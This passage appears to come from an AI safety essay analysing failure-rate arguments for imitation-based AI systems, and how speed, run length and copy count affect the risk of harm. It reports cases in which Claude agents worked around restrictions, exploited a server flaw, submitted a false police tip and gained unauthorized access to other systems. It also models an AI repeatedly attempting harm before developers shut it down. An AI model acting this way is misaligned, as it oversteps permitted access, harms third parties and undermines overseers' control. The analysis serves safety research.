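At 10⁻¹¹ failures per step, the person in the example has 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per working hour, which falls in level 3. The system has 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high even for level 1, although each of its steps is as reliable as the person's. The precedent supports measuring failures per hour, but it doesn't show how to estimate the rate. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods instead of requiring engineers to provide a failure probability.

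Clymer and colleagues warn that the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is too simple when a system attempts harm on its own, because developers would react to failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of getting caught, and the developer shuts everything down the first time an attempt is caught. The chance that an attempt ever succeeds is then at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, however many steps the system takes.

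This works only if the shutdown comes before the next attempt. If the system makes one attempt per subjective year and the developer takes a day to react, another attempt within that day is very unlikely at human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, the system makes 2.7 more attempts on average, which raises the total risk to about 4.6%. A thousand such copies make about 2,700 more attempts, and at least one almost certainly succeeds.

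### Rare acts in practice

AI companies have begun to see rare acts as their models do more work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

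A system that visits enough random webpages will reach situations that few testers would think to check, such as a page for murder tips. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that the tip had gone no further because it was marked as spam. In the 81 days before the police heard about it, a system running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 222 subjective years.

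The October report doesn't give the number of actions that produced these cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Anthropic's September analysis does give totals, for a more serious kind of event in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems:

| Where evaluators looked | Runs with the behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
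| About 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 43 runs of one exercise at the UK AI Security Institute | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's scans. The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and covers a broader range of unsanctioned actions, all by Mythos 5. Even allowing for that difference, no single number describes how often the model does such things, because the share depends mostly on how often it meets situations that provoke them. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

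One would expect reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks to make a system persistent, so a pure imitator might do such things less often. A safety argument for the imitator would still need a rate per year, and the developer would have to know how often the system will meet the situations that bring out its worst behaviour.

### Combining a per-step bound with limits

Defenders of the per-step view have a good reply to all this. Together with limits on speed, length and copies, a per-step bound can yield a per-outcome bound. If *c* copies run at speedup *k* for *t* calendar years, and the operator erases each copy's memory after *L* subjective years, the total number of runs is

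R = c · k · t / L.

If each of the R runs in a period causes the harm with probability at most p, the chance that the harm happens during the period is at most R · p.

Suppose a programmer writes 12,500 lines a year and has a one in a billion chance of causing an irreversible loss in that time. If the system diverges from the programmer by at most a millionth of a nat per line and its memory lasts one subjective year, the inequality behind the earlier table on long runs limits p to about 0.1%. One copy at ten times human speed completes ten runs in a calendar year, so its yearly risk is at most 1%. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit rises to 98%, which is almost no protection. To keep it at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the divergence to about 6.6 billionths of a nat per line, roughly 150 times less.

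The reply is therefore correct, but it asks for a lot:

- The per-step bound has to hold in the situations the system actually reaches, and in the direction that ordinary training doesn't target. No current method certifies a language model to a billionth of a nat.
- Someone has to know the human rate. Establishing one in a billion per year by counting alone would take about three billion person-years without the event.
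- Harm must not build up from one run to the next. If each run leaves notes or unfinished code for its successor, erasing the memory doesn't separate them.
- The limits have to bind everyone who runs the system. A thief who copies the model can ignore them, so the developer has to keep it secure.

The operator should also state the limits in steps instead of hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became 42% faster on the same rack of chips in about a month, so a limit in hours would have let it do 42% more work without anyone deciding to allow it.

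A developer who accepted a tenfold speedup might meet these demands for some narrow tasks. At a thousandfold speedup, the limits would have to be so tight, or the imitation so exact, that the safety argument would no longer rest mainly on the per-step bound.

The table sets the four arguments side by side, without such limits:

| Argument | Bound it needs | Does imitation supply it? | Effect of speed | Effect of longer runs | Effect of more copies |
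|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Per-outcome | No | More thought and more attempts before the date | Projects can outlast a human career | The comparison becomes a large organization |
| Disposition | Whole-run, plus evidence about people in similar circumstances | Partly, and best for acts people never commit | Evidence about people runs out sooner | Small departures add up and values may drift | All copies share one person's faults |
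| Step review | Per-step, if harm can't build up across steps | No, the reviewer does | More happens before anyone can correct it | Little, if corrections keep pace | Same as speed |
| Rare failure | Rate per calendar year | No, at best a rate per step | Multiplies the rate | None, unless mistakes become more frequent | Multiplies the rate |
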